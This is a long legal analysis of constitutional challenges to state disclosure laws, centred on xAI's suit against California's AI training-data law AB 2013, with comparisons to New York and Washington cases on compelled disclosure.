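Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any system they offer to Californians. The law covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. It applies to developers of any size, from start-ups to Google. It exempts some systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense.

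The summary has to address 12 topics. A start-up that fine-tunes a chatbot on medical journals, for example, would have to identify where the articles came from, estimate how many there were, and disclose when it collected them and whether it bought or licensed them. It would also have to state whether they included copyrighted material or personal information, how they served the chatbot's purpose, and whether and why it cleaned the data. It would not have to list the articles. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may learn only a source and a range of dates.

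AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries by January 2026 without suing. OpenAI's summary is very general. It sorts the data behind all the company's systems into broad groups, such as public material and information from users, and gives 2018 as the approximate year collection began.

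xAI sued on December 29, 2025, in the federal court for the Central District of California, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary of its own, as part of a document titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. SB 53, which requires such frameworks, took effect on the same day as AB 2013, but xAI's suit does not challenge it. One possible reason is that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, while AB 2013 makes no such allowance.

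### Three claims with different consequences

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments, and a state could recover from some of them more easily than from others.

xAI's first argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars a government from taking private property without paying for it. xAI argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret, that a secret loses its value once a company publishes it, and that California has offered no compensation. Sokhansanj notes that the law's coverage of older models somewhat strengthens this argument, because their developers could not have known that they would have to describe the data. If xAI won on this ground, California could probably keep the law in force by allowing redactions.

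xAI also argues that AB 2013 is too vague. The law does not define "dataset" or specify how much detail a high-level summary needs, so a developer might publish more than necessary just to be safe. If a court agreed, the legislature could write clearer definitions.

If xAI won on its speech claim, the law would be harder for the state to fix. If the First Amendment protects xAI's silence about its training data, the state could not compel disclosure by redrafting the law. xAI makes this claim only as applied to itself, so it does not have to make the showing that *Moody* requires for a challenge to a whole law. A win would directly protect only xAI, but others could use the reasoning.

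### Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. On the property claim, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but thought xAI had described the industry's datasets in general instead of its own. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and that it had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large. On the vagueness claim, Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

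The judge found the speech claim harder. AB 2013 makes a company address the public, and he read a recent Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), as requiring strict scrutiny for such laws unless the speech is commercial. *Stolfi* concerned an Oregon law that made drug companies explain their prices to a state agency, which published the explanations except for trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit held that the explanations were commercial speech, although they advertised nothing, because they gave buyers economic information about particular products. It then upheld the law under the Central Hudson test.

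Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 does something similar for people choosing between AI models. He gave the example of a customer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data, and he saw "nothing political" in that (order extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*).

xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change what Grok says by exposing supposedly biased training data. Bernal found that the language it quoted about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator. Some customers might choose a model for political reasons, he wrote, but they are entitled to do so, and nothing in AB 2013 suggested a plan to censor models.

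He also distinguished *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit had blocked the content-moderation reports required by AB 587. In a brief supporting California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026) explains that AB 587 required companies to give their views on disputed subjects, while AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where data came from and what is in it, and lets them answer in their own words.

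The distinction works for most of the 12 topics. It is weaker for the two about purpose: how the data serves the system's goals and why the developer cleaned it. xAI emphasizes both on appeal. LASST replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is true when a developer removes duplicates, but less true if it removes material because it considers the material hateful or false.

Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial enough to pass *Zauderer* review. But he applied *Central Hudson*, a test that is harder for the state to meet, because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

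The judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest, and that evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use or that the law requires too much. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under Central Hudson, but had not shown that it was likely to win, as an injunction requires.

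### California would not promise to hold back

California had not enforced AB 2013 when xAI sued because the law had not yet taken effect. Sokhansanj wrote in January that the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. In late November, Popular AI still described an enforcement action as a possibility.

Attorney General Rob Bonta was willing to confront xAI over issues other than training data. In January he demanded that the company stop the creation and distribution of illegal sexual images of real people and children made with Grok, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

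The state argued that xAI lacked standing. After the hearing on February 23, the judge ordered the state to make another filing with more information about enforcement. The state filed four days later. xAI replied that the state had not met its obligation to disclose whether it planned to enforce the law, as Weld reports in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

Bernal ruled for xAI on this point. The company had published a limited summary and clearly did not want to publish more, and the state had declined to disavow enforcement against it. Under Ninth Circuit law, those facts were enough to show a credible threat of enforcement, even though nobody had accused xAI of violating the law.

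Popular AI reports that the California Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, had also asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013. That request made it hard to argue that the threat of enforcement was imaginary.

Bonta could probably have avoided this test of the law by accepting xAI's short summary as sufficient or promising not to sue over it. Either step would have given xAI a much weaker basis for suing. Sokhansanj adds that accepting OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries would also have weakened xAI's property claim, by showing that developers could comply without revealing secrets. But the state would then have given up the chance to demand more detail from xAI, and other developers would have asked for the same treatment.

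Bonta kept the power to enforce AB 2013 and accepted the lawsuit. After the ruling, his department told reporters that it "celebrates this key win" and would continue to defend the law, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). This is limited evidence against the idea that fear of losing a statute controls what his office does, because defending a law is part of an attorney general's job, while starting a case is a choice. Bonta took no public enforcement action under AB 2013 in the nine months after Bernal declined to block it.

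### xAI's case for strict scrutiny

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in case number 26-1591, and Bernal paused the proceedings in his own court. On March 26, three weeks after losing, the company also filed a brief in the US Supreme Court supporting the drug makers who had lost *Stolfi*. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) attacks the precedent behind Bernal's ruling and sets out the company's theory of compelled speech more fully.

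xAI defines commercial speech narrowly, as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement. A company that says nothing about its training data proposes no transaction. xAI therefore argues that a law forcing the company to speak about that data creates speech rather than regulating commercial speech, and should face strict scrutiny. xAI would limit Zauderer review to corrections of misleading advertisements, with a possible exception for traditional health and safety warnings.

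The Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" as speech that only proposes a transaction. xAI left out "usually" when it quoted this, and LASST objects that it did so to make the definition look fixed. LASST also thinks xAI's argument about silence would wrongly exclude food labels, which courts treat as commercial speech even though a food company would rather not print how much saturated fat is in its crackers.

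xAI is on firmer ground when it asks where the state's power would end. If information is commercial because it might affect a purchase, a state could demand almost anything. Shoppers might like to know how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. The Central Hudson test might not provide much protection either. If the state's interest is transparency, then publication always advances it, and any disclosure law can justify itself.

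Bernal tried to avoid that circle by referring to "consumer curiosity", but he left the hard part for later. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues in its opening brief that California had offered no interest beyond consumer curiosity, and that Bernal denied the injunction on speculation that the state might someday show more.

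This may be xAI's best route to a limited win. The state has the burden of justifying a law under Central Hudson, and the Supreme Court has held that the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage generally match those at trial. A gap in the evidence should therefore count against California. The Ninth Circuit could agree without adopting xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech.

### California's defense and its allies

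California told Bernal in February that AB 2013 required only "factual and commercial information" (MLex, *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*, 2026). In July it told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they help customers compare models (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). It also argued that xAI still had not identified a specific trade secret the company would have to publish.

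In a brief filed on July 22, LASST and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups asked the judges to apply *Zauderer* instead of *Central Hudson*. The Ninth Circuit had already held, in the case about Berkeley's cell phone notices, that *Zauderer* applies beyond misleading advertising. LASST compared the summaries to ingredient lists and noted that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison at the February hearing while arguing that training data is a trade secret like a recipe.

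The brief also answers xAI's complaint about bias, arguing that in data work the word often means only that a sample is unrepresentative. A traffic model trained on weekday commutes will do badly on Sundays, and a customer has a practical reason to know about that gap in the data.

To give California more than consumer curiosity to rely on, LASST cites children's safety, privacy and public health, partly because researchers have found child sexual abuse images in several well-known training datasets. These interests are substantial, but a high-level summary may do less about the more serious harms. AB 2013 does not require developers to say whether their data contains such images, so the benefit would depend on a developer naming a dataset that outsiders already know contains them.

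California answers the trade secret claim by emphasizing how general the summaries can be, but to pass Central Hudson it has to show that they are specific enough to help someone. A summary like OpenAI's supports the first argument but makes the second harder to prove. xAI's position is more consistent, since a rival's engineers could learn from details that mean little to an ordinary user. In its reply brief, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

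The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) proposes a relaxed standard for laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public, as long as they do not unduly burden speech. The institute's support makes this case look different from the one over AB 587, in which free speech and press groups defended X as an editor. The institute sees developers as gatekeepers, and its legal fellow Stephany Kim argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that they should not be the only ones to decide what the public learns about their systems.

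The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 raises that question because its list of 12 topics is not exhaustive. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still had to post their summaries.

### What a ruling could do to the frontier laws

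Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could extend to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The fear is reasonable if the Ninth Circuit adopts xAI's definition of commercial speech, because a safety framework, like a data summary, does not propose a transaction. California would then have to defend SB 53 under strict scrutiny, and xAI's lawyers could argue that voluntary publication, or safety testing by the state, would burden speech less. Sokhansanj thinks the same logic could apply to financial, environmental and health disclosures.

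But a three-judge panel ordinarily has to follow earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, including *Stolfi*. The panel could distinguish that case, as xAI asks, because Oregon required drug companies to report to an agency, while AB 2013 requires developers to publish directly. LASST answers that the agency published the reports anyway. The trade-secret protection in Oregon's law is a better ground for distinguishing the case, but a ruling on that ground would pose little threat to SB 53, which also protects trade secrets.

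| If the Ninth Circuit rules that | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on the frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Only speech that proposes a transaction is commercial | Strict scrutiny, which it would probably fail | Strict scrutiny for frameworks and reports in California, and an influential precedent elsewhere |
| The speech is commercial, but California lacks evidence | An injunction for xAI until the state finds some | States would need evidence of what publication achieves |
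| The summaries take trade secrets without payment | An injunction for xAI unless the state pays or allows redactions | A smaller threat, since SB 53 allows redactions |
| The wording is too vague | An injunction until the legislature clarifies it | Depends on the wording of each law |
| Bernal was right to deny the injunction | Remains in force while the case continues | Some help, mainly for disclosures of existing facts |

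A win for California would help the frontier laws less than a broad loss would hurt them. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose mostly past facts, such as when they collected their data. SB 53 also requires them to disclose how they assess future dangers, and the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, nine days before the argument, treated those two kinds of disclosure very differently. A customer choosing a chatbot also has a more obvious use for information about its training data than for a plan to prevent a biological attack. A judge could therefore uphold AB 2013 as similar to an ingredient list and still strike down a duty to publish a risk assessment.

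A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind New York or Illinois. The bigger danger for them is that the Supreme Court takes up xAI's arguments, in this case or another, and narrows what counts as commercial speech nationwide.

LASST's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer that the courts would probably favor California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group in the coalition, also put xAI's chances as "probably pretty low" but compared the case to an existential risk, unlikely but enormously damaging. Both groups are allies of the state. Their estimate seems right for the broadest ruling but may be too optimistic about the narrower ones, since Bernal saw a distinct possibility that xAI would win.

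### Colorado agreed not to enforce a law it was replacing

xAI filed its second suit on April 9, 2026, against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The target was SB 24-205, a 2024 law about AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to publish a statement on how they managed that risk and report known problems to the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

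As in California, xAI objected to Colorado's disclosures as compelled speech, but it also argued that a duty to prevent discrimination would make it change its models' output to suit the state's views. SB 24-205 did not count a system as discriminatory if its purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so xAI could argue that Colorado was favoring one side of a political dispute. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

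Weiser promised not to enforce SB 24-205 while the case was pending, a promise Bonta had refused to make about AB 2013. On its face, Weiser seems to have been backing away from First Amendment litigation.

The timing suggests a more ordinary explanation, since the law was not due to take effect until June 30, 2026, and Weiser could not yet enforce it when xAI sued. The legislature had already postponed it once, from February, after businesses and the governor complained that it was unworkable. A working group convened by the governor had proposed a replacement in March, before the suit. In May, lawmakers passed a narrower law on automated decisions, to take effect in January 2027, and the original never came into force.

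Weiser therefore gave up very little. Defending SB 24-205 in detail would have required his staff to work on provisions that the legislature was about to remove. The suit may have added to the pressure on lawmakers, and it probably explains why he formally committed to restraint in court. But the effort to rewrite the law began before the suit and would explain most of his caution on its own. The case for blaming the lawsuit would be much stronger if the legislature had failed to pass a replacement and Weiser had still declined to enforce the old law after June 30.

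## New York's cases on compelled disclosure

A federal challenge to New York's RAISE Act would go to a trial judge in New York and then, on appeal, to the Second Circuit, which has its own precedents on compelled disclosure and is not bound by the Ninth Circuit's. Attorney General Letitia James, whose office will enforce the RAISE Act, has already defended three other disclosure laws against First Amendment suits.

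| | Hateful conduct law | Stop Hiding Hate Act | Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | *Volokh v. James* | *X Corp. v. James* | *National Retail Federation v. James* |
| What a company discloses | How it responds to users' reports of hateful posts | Its terms of service, plus reports to the attorney general on flagged posts | That an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data |
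| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day | $15,000 per violation per day | $1,000 per violation |
| Trial court's ruling | Blocked the law in February 2023 | Dismissed the suit in August 2026 | Dismissed the suit in October 2025 |
| Position in late 2026 | Back at the Second Circuit after a narrow reading by New York's highest court | Law in force after the dismissal | Law in force while the retailers appeal |

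### How a narrow reading rescued the hateful conduct law

In May 2022, a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo and streamed the start of the attack on Twitch. New York responded with a law, effective that December, that requires social networks to give users an easy way to report "hateful conduct" and to publish a policy on how they will respond to reports. The law's definition of hateful conduct covers posts that incite violence against a group, which states may punish, but also posts that "vilify" or "humiliate" a group, which the First Amendment mostly protects.

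Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sued with the online platforms Rumble and Locals two days before the law took effect. Judge Andrew Carter applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law.

The appeal took two and a half years, partly because the Second Circuit waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Moody*. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), Judge Robinson wrote for a 2-1 majority that the outcome depended on what the law required. If a platform only had to publish whatever moderation policies it had, *Zauderer* applied and the law was valid. People might disagree about the policies, but not about "the fact that they are what they are". Users would learn the terms for using the service, much as diners learn how many calories are in a meal.

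If a platform instead had to address hateful conduct as the state defined it, the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Robinson thought the platform would then have to "build and describe its framework for moderating conduct around the State's definition". She compared that version of the law to AB 587, the California law that the Ninth Circuit had partly blocked.

James's lawyers argued for the first reading and conceded that Volokh could comply by announcing that he would handle all complaints at his own discretion. Robinson did not think this reading was the most natural, so she asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether the text allowed it. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He called the law "about as constitutional as dukedoms" and thought no creative reading could save it.

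The Court of Appeals accepted the state's reading of the hateful conduct law by four votes to three in June 2026. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026) explains that a platform can comply by providing a button for complaints of any kind and a policy of never removing anything. The dissenting judges objected that the majority's reading removed hateful conduct from the hateful conduct law. Mann and Polster expect the Second Circuit to lift the injunction. That court has ordered more briefs but had apparently not ruled by early December.

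James will probably keep the statute, but it will do much less than many legislators seem to have intended, and the state has been unable to enforce it for almost four years. New York's judges could also save the RAISE Act by interpreting it narrowly. If James sued a developer in state court, the judges could do so without waiting for a federal court to ask them what the law means.

### X loses in New York

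Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Stop Hiding Hate Act in December 2024, less than four months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against the law New York had modeled it on. The act requires large social media companies to publish their terms of service and explain how users can report violations. The companies must also tell the attorney general about the posts users report and how the companies responded.

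X sued in June 2025, before the act took effect. Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on August 26, 2026. Stempel (2026) reports that Cronan rejected X's argument that the act violated the First Amendment by threatening X with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". X had won in California with much the same argument.

Cronan probably used a more lenient test than the Ninth Circuit did. His ruling is hard to reconcile with strict scrutiny, which a state can rarely satisfy before either side has presented evidence.

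The decision is also in tension with *Volokh*. Quoting the Ninth Circuit's opinion about AB 587, Robinson wrote that a law requiring platforms to discuss the state's category of hateful conduct would make them take a position on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". X could cite that passage on appeal. New York's best answer may be that Robinson was worried about making platforms organize their policies around a definition the state had written. A law that requires a company to say whether it has its own definition of hate speech is less intrusive, since the company can answer no.

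### The notice about personalized prices

The Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires most businesses that set individual prices using customers' personal data to display the exact sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," as quoted in Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*. The law exempts insurers and some other regulated businesses.

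The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the required notice was misleading even when it was true. It said customers might conclude that pricing algorithms were dangerous, spied on them without consent or set prices that harmed them. A shop that used a regular customer's purchase history to offer a discount might have to display the same notice as one that used it to charge more.

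Judge Jed Rakoff applied Zauderer and dismissed the suit in October 2025. In passages reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he called the retailers' claims about customers' reactions "entirely speculative" and noted that they had not identified any specific misleading part of the notice. They had cited the Ninth Circuit's ruling on cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate, but he thought it did not support their case because they objected only to the notice's "overall message".

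That is a narrow reading of the glyphosate case, which also depended on a warning's underlying message. But the facts were easier for New York, because a retailer knows whether its algorithm used a customer's data.

The retailers appealed that month. The National Retail Federation argues in its January brief, *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026), that Zauderer should not apply. In February, the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting New York. The Second Circuit had apparently not decided the case by early December.

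Lawmakers have moved to ban the practice. In June the legislature sent the governor a bill to prohibit personalized prices for certain products and services, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. The New York City Council approved its own ban in November. A ban regulates what businesses charge rather than what they say, so a First Amendment challenge would be harder to win.

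### Does Zauderer reach further in the Second Circuit?

In 2001, the Second Circuit applied Zauderer well beyond misleading advertisements when it let Vermont require labels on light bulbs containing mercury. It later applied Zauderer to New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus. The restaurants objected that they did not want to suggest that calories mattered more than other nutrients. The court answered that they were free to post other information.

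A 2017 decision quoted in *Volokh* goes further, suggesting that keeping quiet about something important to customers is "presumably" equivalent to misleading them. That helps a state even if the judge would limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception, because a company's silence could count as the deception.

The Second Circuit also defines a controversial fact fairly narrowly. In *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), it considered a New York law that requires employers to include in their handbooks a notice of employees' rights against discrimination over reproductive health decisions. Although the subject is about as divisive as the abortion services in *NIFLA*, the court applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that a law's existence and contents are not controversial even if the policy behind it is.

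In 2014, however, the court blocked a New York City rule that made pregnancy centers disclose whether they provided abortions, emergency contraception or prenatal care, or referred clients for them. Those were facts about the centers' own services, so a disclosure can be true and concern the speaker's own business but still be too controversial for Zauderer. In 1996, the court ruled against Vermont's required labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, holding that consumer curiosity alone does not justify requiring a disclosure.

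The wording of a disclosure seems to matter less than whether the disclosure requires a company to take a side. New York wrote every word of the pricing notice, and Rakoff still upheld it. Robinson would have rejected a hateful conduct policy if the law required the platform to adopt the state's view of what counts as hateful, even if the platform could write the policy in its own words.

Zauderer seems to apply somewhat more broadly in the Second Circuit than in the Ninth, particularly to disclosures of a company's own policies. The Ninth Circuit did not apply Zauderer in X's case because it held that the reports were not commercial speech. Robinson described that holding but did not adopt it. She treated a plain moderation policy as part of the terms of a commercial service. She did not need to decide whether the stricter version of New York's law would regulate commercial speech, because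 that version would fail either way.

### What a developer would take from *Volokh*

Robinson's point about existing policies would help New York defend the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. People may disagree about whether a framework is good without disputing that the developer has one.

But a framework must address catastrophic risk as the state defines it. A developer could argue that this forces it to build its policy around the state's definition, which is what Robinson said New York could not require of social networks. James could reply that Robinson was protecting platforms' choices about which posts to carry. A plan for keeping a model from helping with a biological attack is mostly about the safety of the developer's own product.

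New York would also need to justify the RAISE Act carefully. In *Volokh*, Robinson accepted that a neutral policy would help users choose between platforms, but called its connection to preventing another massacre "tenuous at best", because the law did not require platforms to adopt any policy against threats. The RAISE Act has a stronger connection to safety, since developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

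But that duty is open to another objection. Jacobs feared that the attorney general could punish a platform for failing to follow its own policy to her satisfaction. Robinson replied that the hateful conduct law did not give James that power. The RAISE Act does give it to the attorney general.

Other parts of *Volokh* suggest that a loss for New York would not necessarily block an entire law or protect every company. The opinion says that New York courts should not strike down a whole statute when only part of it is invalid, and it treats the hateful conduct law's two duties as separable. It also leaves open whether Carter could block the law for everyone or only for the three plaintiffs, since the Supreme Court limited broad injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). If one developer won a preliminary injunction against the RAISE Act, James might still be able to enforce it against the others.

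### What the attorney general did while the suits were pending

On October 12, 2023, while Carter's injunction was in force, James sent letters to six social networks, including Rumble, asking for detailed answers within eight days about how they handled calls for violence against Jewish and Muslim people. The letters did not mention the hateful conduct law or threaten any penalty.

Rumble objected through its lawyers at FIRE, the free speech group. James's office withdrew its letter to Rumble, saying it "wholeheartedly" disagreed but wanted to avoid an "unnecessary dispute", according to First Amendment Watch. FIRE still saw a veiled threat to the other five platforms. The office also said Rumble had already provided its moderation policies, so James may have had little to gain from fighting a company that was already suing her.

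In *Volokh v. James* (S.D.N.Y. 2024), the plaintiffs asked Carter to find that the letters violated his injunction. He refused because the letters were voluntary and other statutes let the attorney general ask such questions. One of those statutes, from the First World War, lets her investigate matters of public safety and issue subpoenas with the governor's approval. An attorney general could therefore keep investigating AI companies even if a court had blocked the RAISE Act. But Carter relied partly on a lenient test for official pressure that the Second Circuit had used in a case brought by the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court vacated the Second Circuit's decision a month after Carter's ruling, so a similar letter might be riskier now.

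James moved much faster on algorithmic pricing. The retailers' suit delayed the law, but it took effect on November 10, 2025, about a month after Rakoff's ruling. On November 5, while the retailers' appeal to the Second Circuit was pending, James issued a public alert asking New Yorkers to report businesses that did not display the notice.

On January 8, 2026, the day after the retailers filed their brief, James's office wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart. Shoppers had reportedly seen different prices for identical products from the same stores. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, her office suggested in the letter that Instacart's disclosures might not be "clear and conspicuous". *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (Godoy, 2026) reports that James also demanded the company's pricing agreements with retailers and brands. She said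 she would "not hesitate to take action". Instacart replied that it was complying fully with the law.

The Instacart letter is evidence that James's office is willing to use a disclosure law while a constitutional challenge is pending. But the letter only requested information, which is several steps short of a lawsuit. Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025) explains that under the pricing law, James must first send a cease-and-desist letter and give the business time to fix the problem. She can ask a court for penalties only after that. Most companies would probably change a label once they received a cease-and-desist letter, so the law would not be tested in court again.

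The possible penalties also make the pricing law more attractive to enforce. If a court counted each price shown without the required disclosure as a violation, a company that showed such prices to 5,000 shoppers could owe $5 million, five times the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation. Grocery prices directly affect far more voters than a missing safety framework does.

X's suit is weaker evidence of the office's approach, because X sued before James could enforce the Stop Hiding Hate Act. Mann and Polster mention no enforcement under it in their July 2026 account. Cronan's dismissal gave James a win like the one that preceded her public alert about algorithmic pricing. If she now uses the act against a platform while *Volokh* is undecided, that would be stronger evidence than the Instacart letter that she is willing to risk losing a statute in court, because a law about hate speech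 is much more likely to fail on appeal than a notice about prices.

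## Washington v. Meta: a state that enforced its disclosure law

Washington State has gone much further than James's letter to Instacart, which only asked for information. Its attorney general sued Meta, which owns Facebook, in 2018 and again in 2020 under a disclosure law for political advertising, and in 2022 won a penalty of about $24.7 million despite the company's First Amendment defense. Washington's highest court left the penalty in place in June 2026, and Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case.

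Maryland passed a similar law in 2018, but newspaper publishers persuaded a federal court to block it before the state could enforce it against them.

### What platforms had to disclose

In 1972, Washington's voters approved a campaign disclosure law that requires any business selling political advertising to keep records of the ads and open them to the public. In 2018 the state's Public Disclosure Commission, which regulates campaign money, updated its rules to specify which records digital platforms had to keep.

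The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) sets out the requirements of the state's disclosure law. A platform's records had to include a copy of each ad, the candidate or ballot measure it concerned, the buyer's name and address, the cost and the method of payment. If the platform collected data on the audience that an ad targeted and reached, it had to disclose that too, along with how many times the ad had appeared. Anyone could ask for the records, and the platform had to supply them promptly. It could avoid answering requests one by one if it published everything online.

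Meta already published most of this in its Ad Library, a free online archive opened in 2018. But the library gave some figures only as ranges and left out buyers' street addresses, payment details and the targeted audience. A voter could look up a city council candidate's ad and its approximate price, for example, but couldn't see that the candidate had aimed it at women under 30.

### A cheap settlement, then a second suit

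The state first sued Meta in June 2018, after two people asked for records and did not get everything the law required. In *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Díaz recounts that Meta agreed to a $200,000 judgment that December. The settlement let the state avoid a First Amendment ruling and later helped it portray Meta as a repeat offender.

On December 28, 2018, Meta announced that it would stop accepting ads about Washington's state and local elections. But advertisers could still buy ads using its self-service system, and about 1,600 related to the 2019 elections got through. The journalist Eli Sanders and another requester asked for records about Seattle races. They received incomplete answers and complained to the commission, which investigated and referred the matter to the attorney general.

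Bob Ferguson, then Washington's attorney general and now its governor, sued Meta in state court in Seattle in April 2020. He later added requests from a third person, bringing the total to 12. Meta did not dispute that its answers had broken the law, so the case was about whether the law was constitutional and how much Meta should pay.

### How 12 requests became 822 violations

The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and a judge can triple the total if the violations were intentional. In October 2022 the trial judge ruled for the state without a trial. He found that Meta had not provided complete information on 411 ads that the first two people had asked about. The third had asked for every political ad shown in the state since 2016, which included the same 411, so the judge counted them again.

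That made 822 violations, which at $10,000 each came to $8.22 million. The judge tripled this to $24.66 million. He also tripled the state's $3.5 million in legal fees and costs, bringing the total Meta owed to about $35.2 million, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook*. In a filing with the US Supreme Court, Meta (2026) called the count "double-counting".

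The method of counting affected the penalty more than any other decision did. The table multiplies the trial judge's figures by three times the maximum fine.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Penalty | Who favored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | 12 | $360,000 | Meta |
| Each ad, however many people asked about it | 411 | $12.33 million | Three state supreme court justices |
| Each ad, each time someone asked | 822 | $24.66 million | The lower courts and six justices |

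Three of those six justices still thought the total violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. That left only three votes to affirm the penalty, but no alternative had a majority either, so the penalty stood.

### The First Amendment defense in the state courts

Courts review campaign finance disclosure laws under a First Amendment test called exacting scrutiny. The disclosure must have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored to that interest. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive option, as it would under strict scrutiny. Goldman compares the test to intermediate scrutiny in *Facebook Compelled to Comply With Washington Political Ad Transparency Law*. The US Supreme Court has used exacting scrutiny since the 1970s, reasoning that disclosure may burden political speech but does not stop anyone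 from speaking.

Meta argued for strict scrutiny. The law applied only to political ads, and Meta said that platforms react to disclosure rules differently from campaigns. A candidate who wants to win will accept the paperwork, but a platform can stop selling political ads and earn its money from other ads.

The state's Court of Appeals rejected that argument in December 2024. Díaz applied exacting scrutiny and found that the law served voters' interest in knowing who was trying to influence them. Only Meta had all the information, since even a campaign does not know exactly who saw its ads because Meta's software adjusts the audience as people respond.

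The evidence about cost also hurt Meta. An expert for the state estimated that Meta could comply for about $200,000 by adding a Washington section to its Ad Library. Meta's witnesses said the work would be complex and could make the library unstable, but one conceded that it was technically feasible, and none estimated its cost.

The Washington Supreme Court then split three ways. Justice Helen Whitener and two colleagues applied exacting scrutiny and upheld the law as applied to Meta. They considered several milder options, such as requiring disclosure only in the last 21 days before an election or only to state officials, and decided each would give voters less information. They regarded Meta's ban on political ads as the company's own business decision.

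Justice Salvador Mungia, also writing for three, preferred the *Zauderer* test, although neither side had asked for it. He thought exacting scrutiny was meant for laws that expose people's associations, such as a group's list of donors, while this law only required a company to disclose facts about a service it sold. He agreed that the law would also survive exacting scrutiny.

Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud and two others dissented. She thought strict scrutiny probably applied, but she mainly objected that the trial judge had decided the case without a trial. One of Meta's experts had explained that nearly 7,000 people filed to run for office in Washington in 2020, that no single database listed them, and that it would be hard for software to recognize ads for obscure local races. She wanted a fact-finder to weigh that against the state's evidence.

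Six justices therefore thought the law passed exacting scrutiny, and the other three would have ordered a trial rather than strike it down. But no test won a majority, so the decision is a weak precedent for other disclosure laws.

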